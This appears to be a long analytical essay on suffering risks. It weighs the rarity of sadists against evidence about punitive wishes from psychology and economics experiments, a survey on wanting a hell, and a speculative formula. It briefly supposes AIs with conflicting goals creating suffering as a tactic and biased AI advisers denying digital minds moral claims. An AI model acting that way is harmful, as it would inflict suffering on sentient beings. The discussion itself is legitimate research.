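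If people owned digital minds as they now own software, a sadist could have victims without becoming a dictator. He would need only a computer and neighbours who took a complaint about what he did with it no more seriously than a complaint about a violent game. MacAskill warns that people may talk themselves into the convenient view that digital beings are tools with no moral claims, perhaps with the help of biased AI advisers. People who profited from digital labour would find this view especially attractive. They might oppose inspections or limits on owners because these would burden their own businesses, and so protect the sadist without sharing any of his wishes.

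Indifferent agents can also inflict suffering deliberately as a means. An overseer who whips a slave to make him work faster intends the pain, but he need not enjoy it or think the slave deserves it. In Forethought's example, Alice may carry out her threat against Bob's animals so that others will believe her next one. Baumann imagines such threats in an escalating war. DiGiovanni thinks AIs with different goals might also create suffering as a tactic if they fail to reach a compromise, even if none of them wants it for its own sake and all end up worse off. On a large enough scale, such suffering would be an agential s-risk that the rarity argument does not cover.

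### When kindness is cheap

Skeptics answer that the most convenient way to achieve a goal need not be painful, and that even weak concern will prevent most suffering if preventing it takes little sacrifice.

West's argument from laziness supports the first part of this answer with examples such as trucks replacing mules. But trucks replaced mules because they were stronger and did not get tired. They would have replaced mules that felt nothing too, so the example shows that animal bodies are inefficient and is weak evidence about pain. Digital minds don't have animal bodies, so the trend may not continue with them. The skeptic can reply that we have no reason to expect the opposite trend either. Pain has no apparent use in the fastest programs for sorting a list, and the same might be true of much more complicated programs. It probably depends on the task. A company could do its accounts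 without creating anything that suffers, but a researcher could not make a faithful copy of a suffering animal without creating something that suffers.

One reader thought West had reversed cause and effect. This reader argued that people who cared about farm animals started the effort to grow meat without them, and that changing moral views did more than industrialization to end American slavery. Another reader answered that such changes are slow and patchy, and that about 30 million people are still enslaved today. If moral concern does come first, the history is more encouraging about people who care a little than about strictly indifferent agents, who would never look for a painless method and would adopt one only if it happened to work better.

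The second part of the answer comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who think that with a little concern for sentient tools, owners could avoid most of the suffering and still keep most of the productivity. A civilization willing to give up 2% of its output to spare its tools pain could replace all its suffering minds with painless ones if the painless minds were 1% less productive, but only one in fifteen if they were 30% less productive.

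The answer assumes that using minds that feel no pain would take little extra effort. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how feasible it is to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, he thinks an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely by default, but if it is hard, some agents may not have enough reason to make the effort.

The answer also assumes that the people in charge care at least a little. Forethought discusses one reason they might: advanced AI could make them millions of times richer than people are today, and most people run out of selfish uses for money before altruistic ones. But some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as a wish to collect more and more galaxies. Forethought also estimates that today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. That share would easily cover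 painless minds in the cheap case, but only if the donors chose to spend it on them.

People who care about suffering may still be unable to act on that concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* agrees that low levels of concern could go a long way if politics produces a fair compromise between different values. A dictatorship or an unregulated market might not produce one. A company that used contented minds and worked 1% slower could lose its customers to a rival that used distressed ones, even if the owners of both companies preferred the kinder method. A law requiring both to use contented minds would solve the problem and slow work by only 1%, provided that somebody could enforce it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that present economic and political systems often lead to results that don't match what individuals want, though they expect future agents to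 have better ways of reaching compromises.

Finally, people have to know which of their tools can suffer. A dog in pain yelps, but a program could suffer without any outward sign or complain without feeling anything. Its owner could also train it never to complain. A civilization willing to spend 2% of its output on sparing its tools pain would spend none of it on minds it believed could not feel.

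## How common sadistic and punitive wishes are

A civilization could cause enormous suffering through indifference even if nobody wanted anyone to suffer. The rest of the dispute depends partly on how many people do want others to suffer, which is *f* in the skeptic's formula. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this, or something close to it, with experiments and surveys. Most participants were students or members of online panels who had no real power over anybody. But experimenters, unlike historians, can remove the usual reasons for hurting people and count how many still do it.

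### Everyday sadism in the laboratory

Psychologists used to study sadism mainly in criminals, especially sex offenders. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for it in psychology students. In one experiment, 71 students chose among four unpleasant tasks: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They dropped the bugs in and heard a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

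About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help kill them. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", were more likely to choose the crueller jobs. The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score. Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not.

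This doesn't mean that a quarter of students are sadists, because some may have killed bugs only because they disliked toilets and ice water more. Buckels and colleagues didn't offer a neutral job because they expected most people to take it. The link between the questionnaire and job choice is also fragile, since it was statistically significant only when they adjusted for gender and fear of bugs (*p* = 0.036, compared with *p* = 0.10 without the adjustment).

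In their other experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent they believed was a real person. Before each round, each player chose how loud a blast of noise they could inflict on the other if they won, and the fictitious opponent's setting was always silence. For 32 of the students, sending a blast took no effort. The more sadistic students sent stronger blasts (a correlation of 0.57), but so did the more psychopathic ones (0.62).

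The other 39 students had to count letters in a page of nonsense text each time they wanted to send a blast. In this group, sadism was the only dark trait clearly associated with blasting (0.40). This result is more relevant to the rarity argument, because a person who merely doesn't mind hurting others has no reason to do tedious work for the chance. But the association was only marginally significant once Buckels and colleagues accounted for the other dark traits (*p* = 0.08), and the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

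*Sadism* describes eight later experiments in which Chester and colleagues found that more sadistic people enjoyed aggression more. Their pleasure depended on believing that the target had suffered, as we would expect if they wanted the suffering itself. However, they were in a worse mood afterwards.

These experiments are good evidence that some ordinary people enjoy hurting others, but not of how many do. Sadism varies by degree, and researchers have not agreed on a score above which a person counts as a sadist. American psychiatrists came close to setting a threshold in the 1980s, when they listed "sadistic personality disorder" in an appendix to their diagnostic manual. They later dropped it, partly because it overlapped so much with other disorders.

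Percentages are easier to find for sexual sadism. According to the same review, 21.8% of a sample of 367 men aged 40 to 79 reported sexual fantasies about causing pain. In a sample of 1,040 men and women, 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once. But people outside prison typically do this with a willing partner, and someone who would stop as soon as their partner stopped enjoying it does not want anyone to suffer in the sense relevant to this argument.

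### Destroying a stranger's money

Economists have looked for malice by letting people destroy a stranger's money for no gain. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), Abbink and Sadrieh anonymously paired 40 students at Tilburg University and paid them to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings at no cost.

In one version of the game, each partner could see exactly how much the other had destroyed, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of their decisions. In the other version, a random draw also destroyed some money, so victims usually could not tell whether their partner was to blame, and the rate rose to 39.4%. Students who had earned less were not noticeably more destructive, so envy did not seem to be the reason. Abbink and Sadrieh thought the most likely explanation was that people enjoy being nasty, but they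 acknowledged that students might have expected their partners to be nasty and retaliated in advance.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies of similar games, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases. The rate varied from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games that let players feud. The researchers found no sign that publication bias had inflated these figures.

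It would be easy to read the 30% as the share of people who like doing harm. But in most of these games both players can attack, so we can't tell malice from fear or revenge. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review several studies in which only one player could do damage:

| Study | Attacked when only they could | Attacked when both players could |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 0% | 77.8% |
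| Simunovic and colleagues | 4% | about half |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 11% | not tested in this comparison |
| Kessler and colleagues | 15.5% | not tested in this comparison |

Simunovic and colleagues also offered some players a shield, and most of those who would otherwise have struck first chose it, evidently because they were afraid of their opponent. The cost of attacking may explain part of the range in attack rates across the one-sided games. Players had to pay to attack in Abbink and de Haan's study, where nobody attacked, but not in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues, where 11% did.

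Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, separated the motives by having the same 300 Czech and Slovak students make several decisions. Each student could destroy 30 crowns of another person's money, a little over a dollar, at no cost. In one part, they played the ordinary game. In another, they said what they would do if they knew their partner had chosen to destroy money, and if they knew the partner had not. In a third, they could destroy the money of a richer person who had no decision to make. Someone who wants to do harm, or to come out ahead, would destroy the money every time. Someone who dislikes inequality would also destroy the richer person's money, but someone who only wants to retaliate would not.

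Only five of the students (1.7%) destroyed money whatever the other person did, so the true share among such students could be between about 0.5% and 4%. Staněk and colleagues included people who merely wanted to finish ahead in this group, so the share who wanted to do harm for its own sake may be lower still. Another 6% acted because they disliked inequality, 45.3% never destroyed anything, and 2% were inconsistent. The remaining 45% would destroy a partner's money only if the partner destroyed money too.

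Staněk and colleagues also failed to reproduce the best-known sign of malice, which is that people destroy more when they can hide behind a random draw. Their students destroyed about as much either way, although the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as one that Abbink reported in a later study. But Sanjaya (2023), who reviewed 46 studies in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, named pure spite as one of the two main motives in these games, along with the wish to reduce inequality. However, a study can only measure how common spite is if it separates spite from retaliation, and few do this as carefully as the one by Staněk and colleagues.

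The 45% retaliation rate is reassuring about sadism but not about punitive values. The game was anonymous, the players met only once, and they did not learn the results until the end, so destroying a partner's money could not recover a player's own money or teach the partner a lesson in time to matter. The students who chose to do it apparently wanted someone who had harmed them to lose something too. They were more than 25 times as common as students who would harm anyone, provoked or not, in the same group and with the same small sum at stake. But wanting someone to lose a dollar is very different from wanting them to suffer.

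### Punishing people for being generous

Czech and Slovak students may not be typical of humanity. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) describes an experiment in which people in 16 places played the same game. Members of small groups could put money into a common fund that benefited the whole group, then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In every place, some people punished members who had contributed little, and in some places people punished generous members just as heavily.

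*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* gives examples from both ends of the range. Students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial share paid to hurt people who were more generous than themselves, even though they benefited from that generosity. Herrmann and colleagues found that such punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

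Malice is only one possible reason for punishing a generous stranger. The people who punished low givers were usually generous themselves, so the low givers may have been taking revenge on whoever they thought had punished them. Others may resent somebody whose generosity makes them look selfish. Revenge can't explain antisocial punishment in a single-round game, and in one such game, according to *Sadism*, more sadistic people did more of it, so sadism probably accounts for some of this behaviour. But students in Athens are unlikely to be many times more sadistic than students in Zurich, and the large differences between cities suggest that what people expect from strangers matters more.

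### Punishment that does no good

Experiments on retribution try to separate what an offender deserves from the good that punishing him might do. In *Why do we punish*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) had people read descriptions of crimes and choose a punishment for each. They varied how much punishment the offender seemed to deserve, for example by making the offence more serious or adding extenuating circumstances. They also varied how well a harsh sentence would deter crime, for example by changing how likely the police were to detect the crime and how much publicity the punishment would get.

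If people punish mainly to deter, they should want harsher sentences for crimes that are hard to detect. *Judging the Goring Ox* (2014), a paper on people's wish to punish animals, summarises a test of this prediction by Carlsmith and his colleagues. The sentences participants chose depended far more on what the offender deserved than on deterrence, which hardly affected them. Yet when asked directly, the participants strongly endorsed both reasons for punishing.

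Carlsmith (2006), *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, described three further studies of this gap between what people say about punishment and what they do. In one, students received a random selection of facts about a crime before choosing a sentence. According to the British Psychological Society, those who received facts about how much punishment the offender deserved tended to be more confident in their decision. Carlsmith concluded that people say they value the useful effects of punishment but care most about retribution. Carlsmith (2008), *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar pattern in two nationally representative samples. People liked the idea of laws based on deterrence but rejected what such laws would lead to.

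All of these punishments were hypothetical, and a person might want a murderer locked up for reasons the questions did not cover. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) used real money. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of somebody who had behaved unfairly, and both victims and bystanders often did so even when that person would never learn of the punishment, which meant it couldn't deter anyone or teach the offender anything. *Punishment Without Reason* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2012) described offenders whose punishment could do no further good and found that people still wanted them punished, even when they had trouble saying why.

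The secret punishments come close to the test of the ruler and her prisoner. The experimenters removed every effect of the punishment except the offender's loss, and many people still wanted to punish. This is good evidence that people have an intrinsic wish for wrongdoers to be worse off. It is weaker evidence that they want wrongdoers to suffer, because the offenders did not know they had been punished and may have suffered very little.

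The studies by Carlsmith and his colleagues are also less alarming than they may seem. People who respond strongly to desert want milder punishment for minor offences and for offenders with a good excuse, so their desire to punish has limits. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in Japan during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which participants paid to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open against the government's request. When participants learned that a shop had taken safety precautions or was close to bankruptcy, they reduced donations no more than usual.

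However, people may drop the limit for offenders they think are bad enough. Carlsmith and Avani Sood surveyed about a thousand people on the torture of suspects. Carlsmith wrote for Nieman Watchdog that people approved of torture mainly if they thought the suspect was a bad person who deserved it, and that the chance of getting useful information mattered much less. Supporters of torture usually defend it as a way to get information, so some of them may be describing punitive wishes as practical ones. If officials do this too, it is a reason to doubt that regimes torture only for confessions and intelligence.

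### A survey about creating hell

The experiments on punishment involve prison sentences and small sums of money. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey about something much worse. Althaus and his co-authors questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria.

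Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first was that, if hell did not exist or stopped existing, we should "create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have "a system [...] that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and the third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

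Participants also answered two questions that tested whether they meant it. They chose how long the most evil or extremely immoral people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, from "Not at all" to "Forever", and used a slider from 0% to 100% to indicate what proportion of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever. Althaus and his co-authors called participants' answers "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement (5 or higher), chose "Forever", and put the proportion at 1% or more.

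| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: other four countries | Consistent and concerning: US, UK and Pakistan | Consistent and concerning: China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7% does. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than the number of mass murderers and torturers anyone could name. Religion can't be the whole explanation, because China was among the countries with higher rates and most of the Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics.

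Taken at face value, these answers contradict the claim that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. The skeptic's formula assumes that 1% of people want this, that they have average power, and that they use a tenth of it to cause suffering. Changing only the 1% to 15% raises the share of all power used to cause suffering from 0.1% to 1.5%. This result is credible only to the extent that the participants meant what they said.

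### How far to trust the answers

Althaus and his co-authors excluded almost two-thirds of the people they surveyed. They kept only those who passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, gave a plausible age, and did not give badly contradictory percentages, such as saying that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever. They report similar results under looser and stricter criteria, though a stricter sample of 748 people was somewhat less punitive. The share who thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves eternal pain was more than half in the main sample, but 45% among participants whose percentages added up to no more than 100.

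Pakistan has the least reliable data. Only 13% of participants there met the inclusion criteria, which would leave about 70 people if recruitment was equal across the six countries. Of those who remained, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% (about seven people, on the same assumption) also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The other countries have larger samples, but an average of 180 people per country still gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on a figure of 13%.

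Random clicking is unlikely to explain the 11% figure. A person who answered at random would agree with a given statement about 43% of the time. If the question about duration had around ten options, he would choose "Forever" about 10% of the time. Even if everyone in the sample answered this way, only about 4% would count as consistent and concerning.

A more serious problem is that people may choose the most extreme answer to every question about evil. Somebody rushing through a survey for money may think he is only being asked how strongly he opposes evil people. Althaus and his co-authors raise this possibility. Such a person would agree with the statement and choose "Forever" without having thought about what a thousand years of agony would be like, let alone an eternity. His answers would be consistent because he misread each question in the same way.

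Participants may have wanted to punish fewer people than their slider answers suggest. If the slider moved in whole percentage points, a participant who wanted to punish only a few thousand tyrants and torturers had to choose between 0%, which would spare them all, and 1%, which would condemn 80 million people. This would not explain why a quarter of participants chose 7% or more.

Some participants may also have thought of hell as a deterrent. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that this could help explain why so many people agreed with the statement but did not meet the other conditions. The follow-up questions don't rule this out, since someone who believes that the threat of eternal pain deters others from evil has a reason to choose "Forever". It would be better to adapt the idea of secret punishment from Crockett and her colleagues and ask about a hell that nobody outside it would ever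 hear of.

The higher rates in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey could reflect real differences in values, but they could also come from the recruitment platform or the wording of the questions. The researchers recruited their main American and British samples through one online platform, Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another, Positly. The platforms attract different people. Among Americans, 39% of participants from Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those from Positly, which is closer to the proportion in representative surveys. Professional translators worked on the questions, but words such as "evil" and "deserve" may still carry different meanings in different languages.

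These problems could easily change the figures by a factor of two or three. They seem less likely to bring the figures down to 1.7%, the share of participants in the Czech experiment who harmed others regardless of how those others had behaved. If only a third of the consistent and concerning participants in the United States and Britain meant what they said, about 4% of people there would still want a hell.

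### Most people who want a hell are not sadists

Agreement that we should create hell correlated only weakly (0.25) with scores on a sadism questionnaire. Althaus and his co-authors chose a questionnaire with no items about people deserving to suffer, so that they would not measure the same thing twice. If both traits followed a bell curve, the 15% of people who most wanted a hell would be only about 0.4 standard deviations more sadistic than average, and a typical member of this group would be more sadistic than about 65% of the population. Part of the correlation may come from people who tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

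The wish for a hell was at least as closely related to several items on fanaticism as to enjoyment of pain, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.37 for the fanaticism items. The strongest correlation was with the belief that society should always follow the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. People who want the wicked to suffer forever therefore seem to be distinguished at least as much by certainty and group loyalty as by enjoyment of pain.

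This fits the experiments with money, in which many people would harm somebody who had harmed them but very few would harm just anyone. Skeptics are probably right that sadists are rare, but they have a much weaker case that few people want the guilty to suffer, because nearly every method finds that some wish of this kind is common. The most extreme form, a wish for unbearable pain without end, is much less common than the wish to see a thief go to prison, and the evidence for it comes from a single survey.

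### From a wish to an act

The survey answers had no consequences for anyone, so participants could say what they liked. The experiments with money are better in this respect. Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière compared real with imaginary payments and found that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but otherwise behaved in much the same way. Destroying money is still very different from torturing someone, and people may destroy a stranger's dollar precisely because they know it doesn't matter much. One research team nearly eliminated destruction by presenting the money as the group's common property. The team also reduced it by giving participants something else to do, which suggests that some had destroyed money just because they were bored.

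Karakostas and colleagues found that people in these games destroy less when others can see them and, in money-burning games, when they have to pay for it. In experiments with more than 10,000 students, teenagers and adults, Bauer and colleagues found that about 4% of people chose to do harm when deciding alone, compared with 13% when deciding in a group where nobody could trace the choice to them. The difference shrank when the groups had to discuss and justify their decisions.

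People's willingness to harm others also varies with their peers' behavior, the victim's ethnicity, and local scarcity. In eastern Slovakia, adolescents who saw their peers destroy another person's money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers were peaceful, they treated Roma and others almost alike. In Namibia, 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing destroyed another person's money, compared with 23% from better areas nearby.

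Several of the conditions that make people more destructive would apply to a dictator. He would lose little by being cruel, nobody could hold him accountable, and he could share responsibility with officials who had the same hatreds. But in these experiments, such conditions mostly doubled or tripled the rate of harm, and the harm was the loss of a small amount of money. The experiments don't show whether an ordinary person with punitive wishes would become a torturer if he had the power, or would be horrified as soon as he saw his victims.

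Althaus and his co-authors answer that someone with such a wish might never have to see the victims. They point out that the crew of the *Enola Gay*, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. They suggest that a sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because it would ask what a person wanted and then do it. A careless answer could then matter as much as a sincere one. But people might think longer about their answers if they knew the AI would act on them than they would in a survey that paid a few dollars.

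## Whether a rare wish could cause suffering on an astronomical scale

Even if only one or two people in a hundred want others to suffer for its own sake, how much harm to expect from them depends on how much suffering each could cause and whether anything would stop them. If deliberate cruelty caused about as much suffering as carelessness does for a given effort, the rarity of such people would almost be enough reason to expect comparatively little harm from them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deliberate cruelty could cause far more suffering for the same effort.

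### Minds made to suffer

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare two ways of using the same resources. A civilization that wants work done will build as many digital workers as the work needs and give them whatever feelings make them most productive. Even if these workers suffer, most of the energy goes into the work. Someone who wanted suffering would build as many minds as the energy could support and keep each in the worst state it could experience. They think this might produce orders of magnitude more conscious experience per unit of resources.

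They illustrate the point with the human body. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of conscious experience is extreme. They give no figures for the last two proportions. If we assume that a tenth of the brain's energy supports consciousness and that people spend a hundredth of their conscious lives at the extremes, one part in 5,000 of a person's energy (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01) goes into extreme experience. A mind that used all its energy this way would be 5,000 times as efficient at suffering.

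But a digital worker has no muscles or stomach to power, so the gap between it and a mind made to suffer could be much smaller. If half of its energy went into conscious experience and it spent a tenth of its time in severe distress, the mind made to suffer would produce only 20 times as much suffering with the same energy.

The claim also fits sadists better than people with punitive values. A sadist who doesn't care who his victims are could build whatever kind of mind suffers most per unit of computing. A punitive ruler wants the guilty to suffer, and a newly built mind has done nothing wrong. He would need the wrongdoers themselves, or copies that kept the memories and character for which he blames them, and such minds would probably take far more computing than minds that can only feel pain. Sadists seem to be much rarer than people who wish to punish, but they could cause more suffering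 with the same amount of computing.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are still optimistic, because altruists could use the same methods to create happy minds, and they expect altruists to have far more resources. In the bad futures they consider likely, most agents are selfish or care about things that mean nothing to us, and spend very little on making anyone suffer. This is reassuring about the balance of good and bad, but we can't infer from it how the suffering caused by cruel people would compare with that caused by indifferent people.

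### A calculation with made-up numbers

We can compare deliberate with incidental suffering by adding three quantities to the skeptic's formula. Let *p* be the chance that cruel agents gain lasting power at all. If they do, they hold a share *h* of all resources (the product *f* × *k* in the earlier formula) and spend a fraction *q* of it on causing suffering. Let *e* be the suffering they produce with a unit of resources, divided by the suffering that a unit produces when it is a side effect. Finally, let *s* be the share of all resources whose use causes incidental suffering. The expected amount of deliberate suffering, divided by the amount of incidental suffering, is then

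*R* = *p* × *h* × *q* × *e* / *s*.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that cruel agents will hold 1% of resources and use 10% of that to cause suffering. The expected share of resources used this way is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001%. If each unit of those resources produces 1,000 times as much suffering as a unit that causes it incidentally, and incidental suffering takes up 1% of resources, then *R* is 1, meaning that cruel agents would cause as much suffering, on average, as all the indifferent ones.

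These numbers have no evidence behind them, but the formula shows how far each one could move the result.

| Quantity | Starting value | Most it could raise *R* | Most it could lower *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that cruel agents gain lasting power (*p*) | 1% | 100 times | no limit |
| Share of resources they hold (*h*) | 1% | 100 times | no limit |
| Fraction they spend on suffering (*q*) | 10% | 10 times | no limit |
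| Relative suffering per unit of resources (*e*) | 1,000 | no known limit | 1,000 times, if deliberate suffering is no more intense |
| Share of resources causing incidental suffering (*s*) | 1% | no limit, as *s* approaches zero | 100 times |

Doubling *p*, *h*, *q* or *e* doubles *R*, so their relative importance depends on how uncertain each one is. The fraction *q* has little room to rise. The chance *p* could easily be thousands of times lower than 1%, and nobody knows whether *e* is closer to 10 or to a million. If *p* is one in a million, *R* falls to one in 10,000, and *e* would have to be 10 million to bring it back to 1. Skeptics who are very confident that cruel people will never gain lasting power can therefore dismiss them even if minds made to suffer are extremely efficient, but skeptics who merely think it unlikely also need to address *e*.

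The result also depends heavily on *s*. If kind people remove nearly all incidental suffering, deliberate suffering will make up most of what is left, even if it has not increased.

The suffering could be large even if *R* is small. In a civilization with the resources of a billion Earths, 0.001% is 10,000 Earths' worth. That figure averages a 99% chance of nothing with a 1% chance that cruel agents devote a million Earths' worth of resources to making others suffer. The claim that rare wishes can't cause an s-risk is about the absolute amount of suffering, so the size of the civilization matters as much as the rarity of the wish. Somebody choosing between causes may still reasonably care most about the comparison with incidental suffering.

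### When a cruel person would have enough

The share of his resources a cruel person would spend on causing suffering depends on how soon he would be satisfied. Someone with a scope-sensitive preference for suffering keeps wanting more as the amount grows.

A person who enjoys watching others suffer probably has a low limit on how many victims he wants, since he can attend to only a few at a time. He wouldn't notice the difference if a thousandth planet full of them were added. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes a similar point about selfish wishes in general. Most people would be happy with a galaxy or two, and a frugal person with a single solar system. Moral wishes seem to require more resources. For example, a utilitarian regards a distant, unsettled galaxy as an enormous waste, while an egoist doesn't care about it.

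Even a sadist who used few resources could cause an s-risk. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so one solar system could power a place of suffering far larger than our world. But in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, one solar system would be too small a share to matter much when compared with incidental suffering.

The limit on how much suffering a punitive person would cause depends on whom he wants to punish. He might have a fixed list, such as everyone who fought against him. If the list had 80 million names, or 1% of humanity, and he kept those people in agony for a billion years, the total suffering would be as large as if everyone now alive suffered for 10 million years. But that total would grow only with time, and running 80 million minds would use almost none of a large civilization's resources. If he thought instead that 1% of any population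 deserved to suffer, the number of victims would grow with the civilization. The survey about creating hell asked for a percentage, so we can't tell which of these wishes the participants had.

Althaus and his co-authors suspect that fanatics are maximisers, for whom "no punishment [is] severe enough, no empire extensive enough". Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich, ISIS a global caliphate, and communists a world revolution. Althaus and his co-authors present the opposite view, that fanatics are shortsighted and soon satisfied, as about equally plausible, and they note that Hitler and Mao were often impatient.

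Their examples show a desire for territory and lasting rule, but they are weak evidence of a desire for suffering, because a movement that wants everyone to obey it has fewer people to punish as it nears its goal. The greater worry is fanatics who want punishment for its own sake and keep finding new people they think deserve it, as members of a purity spiral do.

### Whether a cruel wish would survive reflection

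Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to have much better conditions for moral reflection than we have. These agents will probably be more intelligent, have more time, and be able to build on centuries of further philosophy. They might even have machines that let them feel what somebody else feels, and a ruler who had felt a prisoner's suffering might decide to relieve it.

This helps only if the agents care about reflection, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge. They also allow that people who start from different moral intuitions may reach different conclusions however long they think. Digital minds might diverge especially far, because they would lack the common brain structure that partly explains why human cultures are similar.

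We expect reflection to weaken wishes most when they rest on factual mistakes. The punitive ruler's wish would be one of these if her prisoner had not ordered the massacre. Many historical hatreds rested on false accusations, such as the Nazi claim of a Jewish conspiracy. Sadism doesn't depend on any belief about the victim, so learning more about him may not change it. But a sadist may dislike being one. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, some people with dark traits would get rid of their cruel urges if they could, while others approve of them and see empathy as a weakness. The essay raises the question of how many belong to each group but doesn't answer it.

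Fanatics may never start to reflect. Althaus and his co-authors point out that many would reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs. A fanatic asked what he would want if he were a better person might say that he would be more devout and less inclined to doubt. In 1995 Yigal Amir murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, apparently in part because he wanted predictions in the Torah to come true.

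People who aren't fanatics also resist evidence. Althaus and his co-authors cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues (2020) in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In another survey, 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. But these figures are weak evidence of cruelty, since someone can ignore all evidence against a religion that commands mercy.

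Philosophers have thought about punishment for centuries, and some still believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but they have mostly come to favor limits on how much. If future agents reasoned the same way, they might still imprison wrongdoers but not torment them forever. The main reason to doubt this is that theologians have thought about punishment for just as long, and many have concluded that it should never end.

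### Paying cruel people to stop

Altruists might also persuade cruel agents to stop by offering them something they want more. In the example above, cruel agents hold 1% of resources and spend a tenth of that on causing suffering, which is 0.1% of the total. If altruists held 20% of the total, they could offer ten times what the cruel agents were spending and still keep 95% of what they had. Rarity helps here because altruists would need to offer less in total if there were fewer cruel agents.

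Such a deal requires that the cruel agents also want other things, as they do in this example, where they spend nine-tenths of their resources on something else. Althaus, in a comment on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, expects trade to be much harder with people who value suffering than with people who are merely selfish, because a sadist would have to give up the suffering he wants.

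A fanatic may refuse any trade. Psychologists call a value sacred if people won't trade it for anything else, and research that Althaus and his co-authors cite suggests that offering compensation can backfire. Jewish and Muslim extremists have both killed leaders of their own side for being willing to compromise over the Holy Land. If a ruler regarded punishing heretics as a sacred duty, offering him another galaxy to stop would insult him rather than persuade him.

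These studies concern things such as land and holy sites, though, and it is less clear that people treat an enemy's pain as sacred. ISIS burned some of its prisoners alive but reportedly released others for ransom. Fanatics who need money may accept it to spare some victims, if not all.

Paying people not to torture others would also cost more as the altruists became more generous. If altruists paid everyone who wanted to torture somebody, people with no such wish would have a reason to claim it, and perhaps to build torture chambers as proof. The altruists would also need a way to check that the people they paid had kept their word. Althaus and his co-authors think that people find a fanatic's threats easier to believe than his promises, because he openly regards the other side as evil.

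### When nobody steps in

If cruel agents can't be persuaded or paid, the rest of the world might stop them by force. That would be easiest if they held only a small share of power, as today's fanatical regimes do. But Althaus and his co-authors describe a future in which fanatics neither win nor lose, and permanently control a small part of the universe. They argue that 1% of the universe would be enough for astronomical suffering. In our galaxy alone, 1% of the stars is at least a billion.

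They think several powers will probably share the future, partly because no single power has ever ruled the world. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that this will still be true after AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. Their argument then depends on whether the other powers would tolerate a neighbour who tortured people.

Others might fail to stop a small group with sadistic or punitive values, in part because intervention could be too dangerous. North Korea has an economy of roughly $30 billion and runs a network of political prison camps, but nuclear weapons and other means of retaliation protect it from far richer countries. Defenders could have an even greater advantage in space, where an attacker might have to cross many light years to reach them.

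The other reason is that outsiders may not care enough. Many people object on principle to interfering in another country, and some fear seeming intolerant if they criticise a practice with religious support. The victims might be digital minds that outsiders don't believe can suffer. Governments have also helped fanatics who were useful to them, as the Western Allies helped Stalin against Hitler.

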